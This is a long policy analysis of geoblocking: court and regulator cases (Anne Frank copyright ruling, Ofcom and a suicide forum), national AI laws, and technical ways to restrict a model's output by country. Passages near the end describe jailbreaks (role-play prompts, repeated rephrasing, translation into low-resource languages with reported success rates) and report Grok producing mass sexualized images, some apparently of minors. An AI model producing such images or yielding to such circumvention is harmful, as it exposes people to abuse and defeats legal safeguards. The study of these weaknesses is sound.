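The court held, however, that the green box could not count as an effective measure because it depended entirely on users answering honestly. In the Yahoo case, a sworn declaration had helped raise the estimated success rate from about 70 percent to nearly 90. The two rulings are compatible in one respect, since the Paris experts proposed the declaration only for users whom IP addresses could not identify. But a publisher in the EU today could not rely on a declaration instead of a geoblock.

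#### When the publisher is still liable

A publisher that uses no geoblock, or an ineffective one, communicates the work to the public in the protected country and infringes the copyright there. It cannot shift the blame to the company whose VPN readers used to get around the geoblock, because that company has not infringed. The court reasoned that VPNs are lawful tools and that a company supplying one does not itself give anyone access to the work, even if it knows that some customers will use the VPN to access the work.

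The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so the Dutch Supreme Court still had to determine whether the association's geoblock was state of the art. The interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, according to the Court's press release on the case, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026).

How effective a geoblock must be could be a difficult question. The judgment describes a system that relies on IP addresses, a method already available to Yahoo in 2000. Databases have improved greatly since then, and a Dutch court might expect a publisher to refuse known VPN addresses as well. Or it might decide that this would shut out too many lawful readers in Belgium. The test compares costs and side effects, so it allows either result, and the standard will presumably rise as better tools become cheap.

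The Dutch judges had also asked whether it matters how many people in the blocked country are willing and able to use a VPN. The court said that the possibilities of circumvention are part of the assessment, but that a measure can still be effective if other factors outweigh the risk. It set no limit on the share of readers who can evade the block. Proof that some Dutch readers were evading it would not be enough to rule against the association, though proof that most were could still count against it.

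This ruling's reasoning depends on the case being about copyright. A reader in Amsterdam who opens the manuscripts through a VPN takes away some of the Fund's control over its property but physically harms nobody, and readers in Belgium have a clear right to the same pages. The judges did not have to consider material that could kill the person who reached it, a problem that a British regulator was dealing with in the same month.

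### The suicide forum in Britain

The first service Ofcom investigated under Britain's Online Safety Act was an online forum about suicide, run from the United States. Ofcom links it to over 130 deaths in Britain, while the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, says at least 164. Ofcom has not named the forum or its provider.

The Act applies to a foreign service if people in Britain can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Such a service must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in Britain, so content that does either is illegal under the Act.

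Ofcom lets services block British users instead of meeting these duties, and describes this as "their choice" in *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025). The regulator then checks whether the service consistently keeps the block in place and does not promote ways around it. These conditions resemble the reasonable-measures standard, but they concern the provider's conduct more than the quality of its technology.

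#### From a voluntary geoblock to a fine

Ofcom opened its investigation on April 9, 2025. The provider repeatedly claimed that British law did not apply to it, but on July 1 it blocked British IP addresses. The page shown to British visitors promoted ways to get around the block until Ofcom intervened and the provider removed the promotion. In October Ofcom said it would monitor the geoblock and might reconsider the case's priority.

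Bereaved families and a survivor wrote to Ofcom's chief executive on November 4. In the Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom’s investigation into the suicide forum* (2025), they argued that British users were still active on the forum and other families had reported suspected deaths since the geoblock began. They also warned that the forum had used voluntary geoblocks elsewhere, including in Australia, to make regulators lose interest. If Ofcom closed its investigation, the provider could lift the geoblock the next day.

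The families read the Act strictly. People in Britain could still use the forum and it was still dangerous, so they thought both conditions for applying the Act were met, whatever the provider had done about IP addresses. They asked why Ofcom had not sought a court order requiring internet providers to block the site.

That same day, the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that a mirror site, a copy of the forum at another address, was open to British users. Ofcom confirmed this and contacted the provider, which soon took the mirror site offline. Ofcom (2025) then made the investigation a priority but said that its general approach to geoblocks had not changed.

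Ofcom also found that registered British users could still log in without a VPN, which was decisive for the legal case. Antoniou (2026) explains in *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* that this access meant the forum still had links to Britain and remained within the Act. Ofcom did not need to decide whether VPN use alone would have had the same effect.

On May 13, 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined the provider £950,000. It found illegal material throughout the investigation, some of which the provider itself had pinned or reposted, and described the violations as serious and deliberate. The provider's attempts to restrict British access had been ineffective and inconsistent. Ofcom gave it ten working days to comply and began preparing to ask a court to order a block.

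#### Why Ofcom stopped there

The provider then closed the login route that Ofcom had identified. On July 20, eleven days after the Anne Frank judgment, Ofcom announced that the improved geoblock was the most the Act could achieve. The vast majority of British users without a VPN could no longer open the forum. Ofcom (2026) acknowledged that people with VPNs and a very small number of registered users still could, the latter for technical reasons that did not seem to be the provider's fault.

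Ofcom could find no further change that would materially reduce British access without affecting users in other countries, whom the Act does not cover. Presumably this ruled out blocking all VPN users. The territorial limit led to much the same result as in the copyright case, although far more was at stake.

This conclusion also prevented Ofcom from seeking a court-ordered block. The Act allows one only while a service continues to break the law, so a service that complies cannot be blocked even if it is dangerous. Ofcom considered asking for a conditional order that would take effect automatically if the provider lifted the geoblock, but the Act has no procedure for that. The fine remained unpaid after its June 12 deadline, but nonpayment alone is not a ground for a block either.

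Families and charities condemned the decision. Adele Walton, whose sister Aimee died in 2022, attended the meeting where Ofcom told the families about it. In *The Online Safety Act is supposed to make Britain’s internet a safe*, Walton (2026) writes that bereaved parents there got past the geoblock in seconds. She objects that Ofcom is trusting the forum's operators to keep others out, and calls for a public inquiry. Samaritans called the outcome a missed opportunity and questioned whether the Act was fit for purpose.

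Ofcom had already defended the decision when announcing it, saying that it had used its powers "to the fullest extent possible" and that only the government and Parliament could change them. It also acknowledged that the result might not bring closure to the families, and promised to act quickly if the geoblock disappeared. In response to the broader complaint that it works too slowly, Ofcom told a parliamentary committee that it must consult, gather evidence, respect human rights law and hear from the companies it investigates. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, considers such constraints inevitable when a regulator is given powers this wide.

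The families' demonstration proves that the geoblock can be evaded, which Ofcom does not dispute. It is weaker as an argument for the court-ordered block they wanted, because a VPN also gets around network blocking. Their argument about trust is harder to rebut, because internet providers would run a court-ordered block and the forum's operators could not lift it whenever they chose. The current geoblock depends on those operators, who promoted ways around it and left a copy of the site unblocked.

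A conditional order would reduce that dependence without extending British law to other countries. Ofcom and the government are reviewing whether to strengthen the power to seek court-ordered blocks. Meanwhile, major search engines have removed links to the forum, and Ofcom has told internet providers that its rules on equal treatment of traffic allow their content filters to block suicide material.

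## What governments require or propose for AI

Ofcom could accept a geoblock from the suicide forum because the Online Safety Act applies to a foreign service only if people in Britain can use it. Some AI laws also apply based on where the user is, but others apply based on where a company sells its product, where someone uses the result, or where the developer is. This link to a country is the law's territorial trigger, and a geoblock does little when the trigger is something other than the user's location.

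The laws also differ in what they restrict. A government can control what a model produces, what people use it for, who has access to it, or whether its developer may release it at all.

### What chatbots may produce in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, restrict outputs broadly. In Sidley's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to services that generate text, pictures or similar material for "the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China". Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it and correct the model, for example by training it further.

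The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to people in China, wherever the companies are incorporated, according to White & Case's *AI Watch global regulatory tracker China*. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* explains that they do not cover research, or business applications that the public cannot use directly. A factory in Shenzhen can therefore give its engineers an internal chatbot without following these particular rules, but a public chatbot built on the same model must follow them.

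A foreign company can avoid this trigger with a geoblock, because if it keeps out users in China, it is no longer offering them a service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Chinese internet regulator have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means network blocking. Since September 2025, separate Chinese rules have required providers to label AI-generated content, partly with data hidden in the file. Unlike a geoblock, such a label can stay with the file when someone sends it abroad.

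### The EU's two triggers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, reaches foreign companies in two main ways. First, it applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines* explains. Second, under Article 2(1)(c), it covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A provider develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses one for professional purposes.

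Without the output clause, a company in Paris could avoid the Act by hiring a contractor abroad to run a regulated system and send back only the result. The Act's preamble gives a similar example, but its wording, output "intended to be used in the Union", is narrower than the article's. Courts can use the preamble to interpret the Act, but it cannot override the articles.

The clause determines who has to follow the Act's other rules, but does not itself forbid any particular answer. The EU added to those rules in 2026 with an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27. Since December 2, it has banned AI systems that digitally undress people or generate child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Its wording includes "placing on the market", according to *Digital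 omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Because that part of the ban concerns the EU market, a developer abroad can apparently avoid it by not offering the tool there. It is less clear what happens if the developer relies on a geoblock and some Europeans get past it. The Court of Justice accepted an imperfect geoblock in the Anne Frank case, but it was interpreting copyright law.

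### Britain's criminal law and its chatbot gap

In Britain, section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, makes it a crime to supply AI tools for creating fake intimate images, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offense as "making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool or service" that can generate such images. The government was targeting "nudification" tools, but that summary could cover any image generator that can digitally undress someone. How far the offense reaches general image generators will depend on the Act's exact definitions.

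The Act also makes it a crime to deal in AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material. A separate UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published 12 days after the Act became law, still described these models as "not currently illegal in the UK". Either the offense had not yet taken effect, since British acts often let ministers decide when individual sections start, or officials had copied the sentence from an older text.

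British law restricts users as well as toolmakers. Kingsley Napley notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create or request an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. In January 2026 the government announced that it would make both acts priority offenses under the Online Safety Act, as two ministers recalled in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). Online services must take active steps against priority offenses instead of waiting for complaints.

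Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and for services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that answers one person in private and does not search the web may be neither. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that Ofcom has indicated the law probably already covers AI-generated content, but that doubts remained. It also describes a new offense in the Crime and Policing Act aimed at people who develop or offer chatbots that generate prohibited material.

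The wider change depends on further regulations. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to do this by amending the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which does not require a new act of Parliament. If the territorial test stays the same, a foreign chatbot company could presumably block British users instead of meeting the new duties, as the suicide forum did.

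### The therapy app that left Illinois

Since August 2025, Illinois law has prohibited any person or company from acting to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary support, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) from IDFPR, the state's licensing department. The department can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

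Several news reports called Illinois the first state to ban AI therapy, but *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* counts it as the second. The disagreement may come from differences between the two states' laws.

At least one service withdrew from Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* reported that Ash, an app marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy", had stopped accepting new users there. According to The Express Tribune, the company attributed the block to pending policy decisions, and wellness apps such as Calm remained legal. Residents lost access to the whole app even though the state had restricted one use.

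That outcome made sense for a company whose main product was therapy. The maker of a general chatbot has more reason to change how it responds to requests for therapy, because leaving Illinois would mean losing every customer there, including those who only want help with spreadsheets. The law also leaves unclear when a general chatbot is providing therapy. It clearly covers a company that advertises an AI therapist, but a user may describe months of depression to a chatbot that isn't marketed for therapy.

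A state-level geoblock is also harder to run than a national one. Chicago borders Indiana, so if Ash relied on IP addresses alone, it would probably turn away some people in Indiana and admit some in Chicago.

### Russia's abandoned ban on foreign models

Russia considered a much broader access restriction. Its digital ministry opened a consultation on an AI bill on March 18, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft federal law*. The Mainstream (2026), an Indian news site, quoted a provision under which "cross-border artificial intelligence technologies may be prohibited or restricted" in cases set by Russian law. Officials said this included systems that send users' data and queries outside Russia. CADE's *Russia proposes powers to restrict or ban foreign AI tools* named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the possible targets.

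Data crossing the border triggered the ban, so a chatbot that gave an acceptable answer could still have fallen under it if it produced the answer on a server abroad.

By June the government had dropped the power from the bill. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026), businesses had complained that the bill would raise their costs and cut Russians off from advanced technology. Experts also pointed out that many Russian services were built on foreign open-source models such as DeepSeek, so a ban would have shut down working products. The law firm Denuo (2026) confirms that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on July 8 without a ban on cross-border AI.

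Russia's AI law kept a narrower restriction, under which the government may require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only "sovereign" or "national" models, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). Both kinds must be developed by a Russian company. A sovereign model must also run in Russian data centers, while a national one may include foreign open-source components. These rules take effect on March 1, 2027. Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

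Both kinds of model must also comply with Russia's "traditional moral and spiritual values". This requirement also restricts outputs, but it applies to the model regardless of where the user is. If a Russian developer trains a model to meet it, users in every country will face the same limits unless the developer builds a separate version for export.

### American bills aimed at developers

Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026, none of which has become law, would instead regulate the companies that build the most advanced models and the decision to release those models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

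Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised one. Under both bills, independent organizations would do the testing.

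The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. The bill goes further. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the government could make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

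A developer could not comply with these rules by geoblocking, because they don't regulate outputs by region. Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer would have to submit to testing even if nobody outside the company could use the model. If regulators blocked a model's release, people in France and Japan would presumably not get it either, even though neither country had objected. In that respect, restricting a release is more like removing content worldwide than withholding it in one country.

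### Few rules expressly call for geoblocks

Few proposals explicitly call for an AI model's answers to depend on the user's location. None of the laws and bills described here expressly requires it, and none has instructions as detailed as Pennsylvania's for locating gamblers. Lawmakers generally prohibit something within their territory and let companies decide how to comply. When X promised to geoblock some of Grok's images, it chose that method itself. Other governments have acted against a particular service under existing law, as Italy did with ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

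| Rule | What it restricts | Territorial trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Outputs | Service offered to the public in China | In force since August 2023 |
| EU AI Act, output clause | Nothing by itself; extends the Act's other rules | Output used in the EU | In force, but some of the Act's duties start later |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Release and use of a tool | Mainly the EU market | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
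| British offense on nudification tools | Making and supplying a tool | Normally, conduct in Britain | Adopted April 2026 |
| British online-safety duties for chatbots | Outputs | Mainly, whether people in Britain can use the service | Planned through further regulations |
| Illinois therapy law | A use | Service offered to the public in Illinois | In force since August 2025 |
| Russia's March draft | Access to foreign models | Data sent out of Russia | Dropped |
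| Russia's AI law | Which models sensitive sectors may use | Where the developer and data center are | Adopted July 2026; model rules start March 2027 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Development and release | The developer and its model | Proposed |

A geoblock fits the Chinese and Illinois rules best, because they apply to services offered to people in a particular place. It fits the EU's output clause poorly, since a user can be in one country while the output is used in another.

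### An answer from Texas used in Paris

Suppose a company in Paris hires a recruiter in Houston to fill a job in its Paris office. The recruiter gives a chatbot 40 applications, asks it to rank them, and emails the ranking to Paris. The company interviews the top five applicants.

The AI Act covers the recruiter, a deployer outside the EU who knows that the company will use the output in Paris. The company itself may not count as a deployer because it never operated the chatbot, a loophole that the output clause was meant to close.

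It is less clear whether the Act covers the chatbot's developer. Under the wording of Article 2, it does, because someone used the output in the EU, even if the developer had never heard of the job in Paris. The preamble's reference to intended use would narrow this, but it does not specify whose intention counts. The Act covers the developer if the recruiter's intention counts, but may not if the developer's does. This hardly matters for a large developer, which probably sells its chatbot in the EU and falls under the Act anyway. It matters more for a small American company that has deliberately stayed out of Europe.

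The ranking could come under the Act without breaking it. The Act treats AI systems for selecting job applicants as high-risk and imposes extra duties on their providers and deployers, but the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 for these systems. Until then, the ranking would break the Act only if it violated a rule already in force, such as one of the bans. French discrimination law and EU data protection law apply to the company in Paris regardless.

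The other rules add little. The recruiter offers nothing to the public in China or Illinois. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but it would apply in the same way if the job were in Dallas. The three federal bills concern whether the developer could release the model at all, regardless of where the email goes.

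A geoblock could not have prevented this. The developer would correctly locate the recruiter in Houston and allow the request, even with a perfect location check and a complete ban on VPNs. The email then carries a copy to Paris without the developer seeing it, much as a screenshot can carry a post into a country where X withholds it.

The developer could instead refuse to rank job applicants for anyone, but that would impose the EU's rule on Texans hiring for jobs in Texas. It could forbid customers to use the output in Europe, but it would have trouble finding out whether they obeyed. Or it could scan the request for signs that the job is in Paris, which might work in this case, but the recruiter could delete the address.

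The result changes if the email contains a picture. Suppose a man in Houston uses an app to make a fake nude from a photograph of a former colleague in Paris, then emails the image to her coworkers. Because the app's maker has geoblocked the whole EU, it can argue that it never placed the app on the EU market. The man is probably not a deployer because he was acting privately. French criminal law on sexual deepfakes could apply to him, if French authorities could enforce it against him in Texas. The geoblock may therefore keep the app's maker from violating the EU ban without protecting the woman in Paris.

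## Restricting what an AI model produces in one country

Instead of geoblocking its whole app, a developer can restrict some of what its model produces in a country. It can give the model extra instructions, filter requests and answers, train a separate national version, or switch off one feature. These methods usually start with a location check, so a VPN can defeat any of them, and each has other weaknesses.

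### Instructions and filters

Adding instructions is the easiest method. Before a chatbot processes a user's message, it receives a block of text from the developer, called a system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. Suppose a developer has to keep its chatbot from denying the Holocaust in Germany. When a user's IP address is German, the developer's software adds a few sentences to the system prompt. They might forbid the model to deny or downplay the Nazi genocide, but allow it to explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong. The model then generates its reply from both the instructions and the user's question. If the law changes, the developer only has to edit the text.

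The model usually follows such instructions, but it is not guaranteed to. The user's message also shapes the reply, and a cleverly written one can override the developer's instructions, for example by asking for a speech by a character in a novel. This is called jailbreaking. AI models are also nondeterministic, meaning the same request can produce different replies (Albergotti, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, 2026). A model that obeys an instruction in ten tests may still break it in the eleventh. It may also apply the instruction too broadly and refuse lawful questions about the Nazi period.

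A filter is separate software that checks text going into or coming out of the model. A request filter estimates how likely a message is to seek forbidden content. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the user gets a standard refusal and the model never receives the message. An answer filter checks the draft reply in the same way. It can catch a forbidden answer to an innocent-looking question, but the developer must either delay the reply until the check is finished or risk deleting it while the user is reading. In early 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw it begin answers on politically sensitive subjects and then replace them with a refusal.

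Even an accurate filter can refuse many more lawful requests than illegal ones. Suppose that people in Germany send a chatbot 10 million messages a day and that 1,000 of these ask for illegal Holocaust denial. A filter that catches 95 percent of the illegal requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest would let 50 illegal requests through and refuse about 50,000 lawful ones. Fewer than 2 percent of its refusals would be correct, and many of the rest would probably go to people asking about Nazi history. The developer can raise the filter's threshold to refuse fewer lawful requests, but then more illegal ones get through.

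### A separate national version

Training a national version changes the model itself. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a local market through post-training, which means further training of a finished model, because retraining it from scratch would cost too much. The developer collects examples of the answers it wants, trains the model to produce similar ones, tests the result and offers it in one country or to one customer. Post-training can improve a chatbot's command of a local dialect as well as restrict what it produces.

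Such training usually makes an answer less likely without erasing the underlying knowledge, so a jailbreak may still produce the answer. The training can also affect related subjects that nobody meant to restrict. Whenever the developer releases a better global model, it has to repeat the training and tests or leave the country with an older version. If the global version stays available, anyone who prefers it can switch.

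A national version is also hard for users to recognize. People notice when a filter produces a refusal, but a model trained to describe a government favorably gives a normal-looking answer, and a user would have to ask another version the same question to discover the difference.

### Switching a feature off

A company can turn off a feature in one country without judging any content. The software checks the country, then hides a button or rejects every request for that function. When Apple introduced its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, in October 2024, it left them off iPhones sold in mainland China. They were also unavailable on an iPhone bought elsewhere if the phone was in mainland China and its owner's Apple account was registered there. A visitor with a foreign phone and account could therefore keep the features, but a resident couldn't get them by buying a phone in another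 country.

Apple wanted to turn the features on eventually. In February 2025 Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. The journalist Mark Gurman reported a plan to run Apple's own models on the phone, with an Alibaba layer on top that could filter answers to satisfy the Chinese authorities.

Switching a feature off is the most reliable of the four methods, as long as the developer covers every way of accessing the service. Its main drawback is overblocking, because it removes every lawful use along with the forbidden ones.

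### Why an answer is harder to withhold than a post

In July 2025 an Ankara court ordered a block on Grok posts that the authorities said insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. This was Turkey's first such order against an AI chatbot. The authorities had identified about 50 posts, according to Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who co-founded İFÖD. The order treated Grok like any other account on X. This worked for the identified posts because each had an address that X could add to its list of withheld posts, but the order could not cover insults Grok had not yet posted.

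To prevent an insult to the president, xAI would have to define what counts as one and recognize it in any wording. The Court of Justice spared Facebook that kind of judgment in its 2019 ruling on reworded posts, but a chatbot filter has to classify thousands of new sentences a day.

Users can also retry a request that a chatbot has refused. Someone in Istanbul who reopens a withheld post from the same connection will see the same notice each time. But if a chatbot's restriction fails in 5 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a user who rephrases the request 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting the answer at least once. The user can also split a forbidden question into several harmless ones, or ask the chatbot to summarize a text that contains the answer.

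Users can also get around a restriction by translating their requests. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English requests into languages that appear rarely in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with about 1 percent of the English requests and 53 percent of the Zulu ones. An attacker who tried several of these languages in turn would have succeeded with 79 percent of the requests. Later models probably resist this method better, but a country-level restriction still has to work in every language that the country's residents can write themselves or produce with a translation tool.

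Refusals also vary by language when users aren't trying to evade them. In *The Silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2023) asked three chatbots political questions in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Google's Bard consistently avoided questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google's own search engine provided the information. But language is a poor substitute for location, because a restriction on answers in Russian also affects Russian speakers in Berlin and Riga, and a person in Moscow can avoid it by writing in English.

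*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels et al., 2025) compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations. It found that models refused or left things out mostly in ways suited to the developer's home audience, so a model's origin can matter more than its user's location. Neither study measured geoblocks, because the researchers varied the language of the questions but not the country they were sent from. To isolate a geoblock, they would have to send identical questions from several countries, and repeat each one many times, because a model's answers can vary even when the question and country stay the same.

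### OpenAI's promise to label omissions

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) sets out the company's rules for adapting ChatGPT to individual countries, a practice it calls "localization." It describes a pilot in Estonia, where students use a version of ChatGPT that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Some limits apply to every version, including those OpenAI builds with governments. For example, OpenAI promises not to let its models enable mass surveillance or persecution, or be used to erode participation in civic processes.

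OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A local version may sound different, but OpenAI says that localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If ChatGPT leaves something out because of a legal requirement, it will state in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

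This would tell the reader more than Twitter's withheld notice, which did not describe the missing content. But OpenAI does not promise to name the authority that made the demand, or to provide anything like Twitter's public archive of demands or the country code that let researchers count withheld posts. OpenAI's promise also lacks the exception for sealed orders in X's promise to notify authors, so it is unclear what ChatGPT would do if a court prohibited the notice as well as the content.

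OpenAI's notices are also much harder to check. A post withheld in Turkey remains readable in Texas, but a ChatGPT answer has no complete original stored elsewhere. A researcher could ask the same question from another country, though the two answers would differ somewhat even without a restriction.

OpenAI's two promises can conflict. Suppose a country bans any statement that its army killed civilians in a certain war, and a student there asks ChatGPT for a history of the war. ChatGPT could leave out the killings and say that the law prevented it from describing the army's conduct. The notice would help the student by showing that something was missing, but the remaining facts would still make the army look better than a full history would. OpenAI can keep its promise about balance only if the notice counts as part of the answer, or if ChatGPT refuses to write the history.

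The notice is also easier to provide with a filter than with training. Filtering software has a record of what it removes and can trigger a notice. If OpenAI instead trained a national version to avoid a subject, the model would never generate the missing passage, so there would be no removal to record. OpenAI would have to train the model to include a notice when it omits something, then test whether it did so reliably.

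### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported in Semafor that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. People familiar with the project said this version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

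That hope seems to contradict OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts, but the promise may not apply. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the country's government, while the company's policy applies the promise to products it offers directly to consumers. A chatbot for civil servants could therefore follow the government's line without clearly breaking the published policy, unless it broke a rule that applies to every version, such as the ban on manipulation. The distinction would matter more if officials used the chatbot to write information for the public.

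Ordinary users in the UAE were to keep the global version of ChatGPT, with changes only where Emirati law prohibits content and a notice when that happened. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT tells a user asking about gay rights that the request violates local law. The user would learn the real reason for the refusal but would not get an answer, and a broad filter could also block a factual question about the law itself.

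OpenAI also has financial reasons to accommodate the UAE. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was looking for another $50 billion in early 2026. Albergotti nevertheless expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because people can run open-weight models on their own devices without restrictions.

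OpenAI's later announcements in Abu Dhabi concern administration more than speech. On November 2, 2026, after Altman met the emirate's crown prince, the two sides signed four agreements covering government services, energy, investment and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes a related pilot in which AI helps check applications to import food while officials make the final decisions. In Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), an Abu Dhabi official dated the partnership to early 2026, about when Albergotti described the special version. The announcements do not establish whether OpenAI delivered a version with political or speech restrictions.

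### Grok's image flood and the first national blocks

The OpenAI case is mostly about plans, whereas X's restrictions on Grok are the best-documented attempt so far to limit an AI model's output by country. They followed a crisis that xAI had largely created. In 2025 the company launched an image generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around December 29, Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform. Users could select a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to "put her in a transparent bikini", a request that Fortune (2026) found still worked on January 6. Grok's images were publicly visible, so they spread easily.

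*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated 3 million sexualized images of all kinds in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. CCDH classed 65 percent of 20,000 sampled images as sexualized and 101 as likely sexualized depictions of minors, then extrapolated to the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X (PPC Land, *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images*, 2026).

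The larger figure is statistically reliable if the sample was random, although people may disagree about what counts as sexualized. The estimate for children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images. Chance alone could move it up or down by about a fifth, to roughly 19,000 or 28,000.

On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The standalone Grok app still generated images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked Grok altogether. The Philippines became the third country to block it, after X announced tighter restrictions, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily.

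### A geoblock "where it's illegal"

On January 14, X announced two restrictions. The first applied worldwide and prevented the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The second was the geoblock, which stopped the Grok account and Grok within X from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW.

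X did not list the jurisdictions it geoblocked, so a user who received an image could not tell whether the block had failed or had never applied. X would also have had to work out the law in every country and every American state, because laws on such images differ over whether they cover bikinis or only nudity, and whether they ban making the images or only sharing them.

The geoblock also left some ways of using Grok unrestricted. X's statement mentioned the Grok account and Grok within X, but not the standalone website or app. The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images on both, and through an "Edit image" button on X. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that a free account in California could generate images of people in bikinis. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more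 scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* also reported that the standalone app was still making explicit pictures.

The restrictions reduced what appeared in public. *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that had been sampling Grok's images, reports that the share of problematic images on X had fallen below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. X announced the geoblock only on January 14, so the earlier payment requirement or unannounced safeguards probably explain most of the drop. On Grok's own website and app, AI Forensics could generate far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity. Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that a separate AI Forensics analysis in mid-January found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of Grok users' content.

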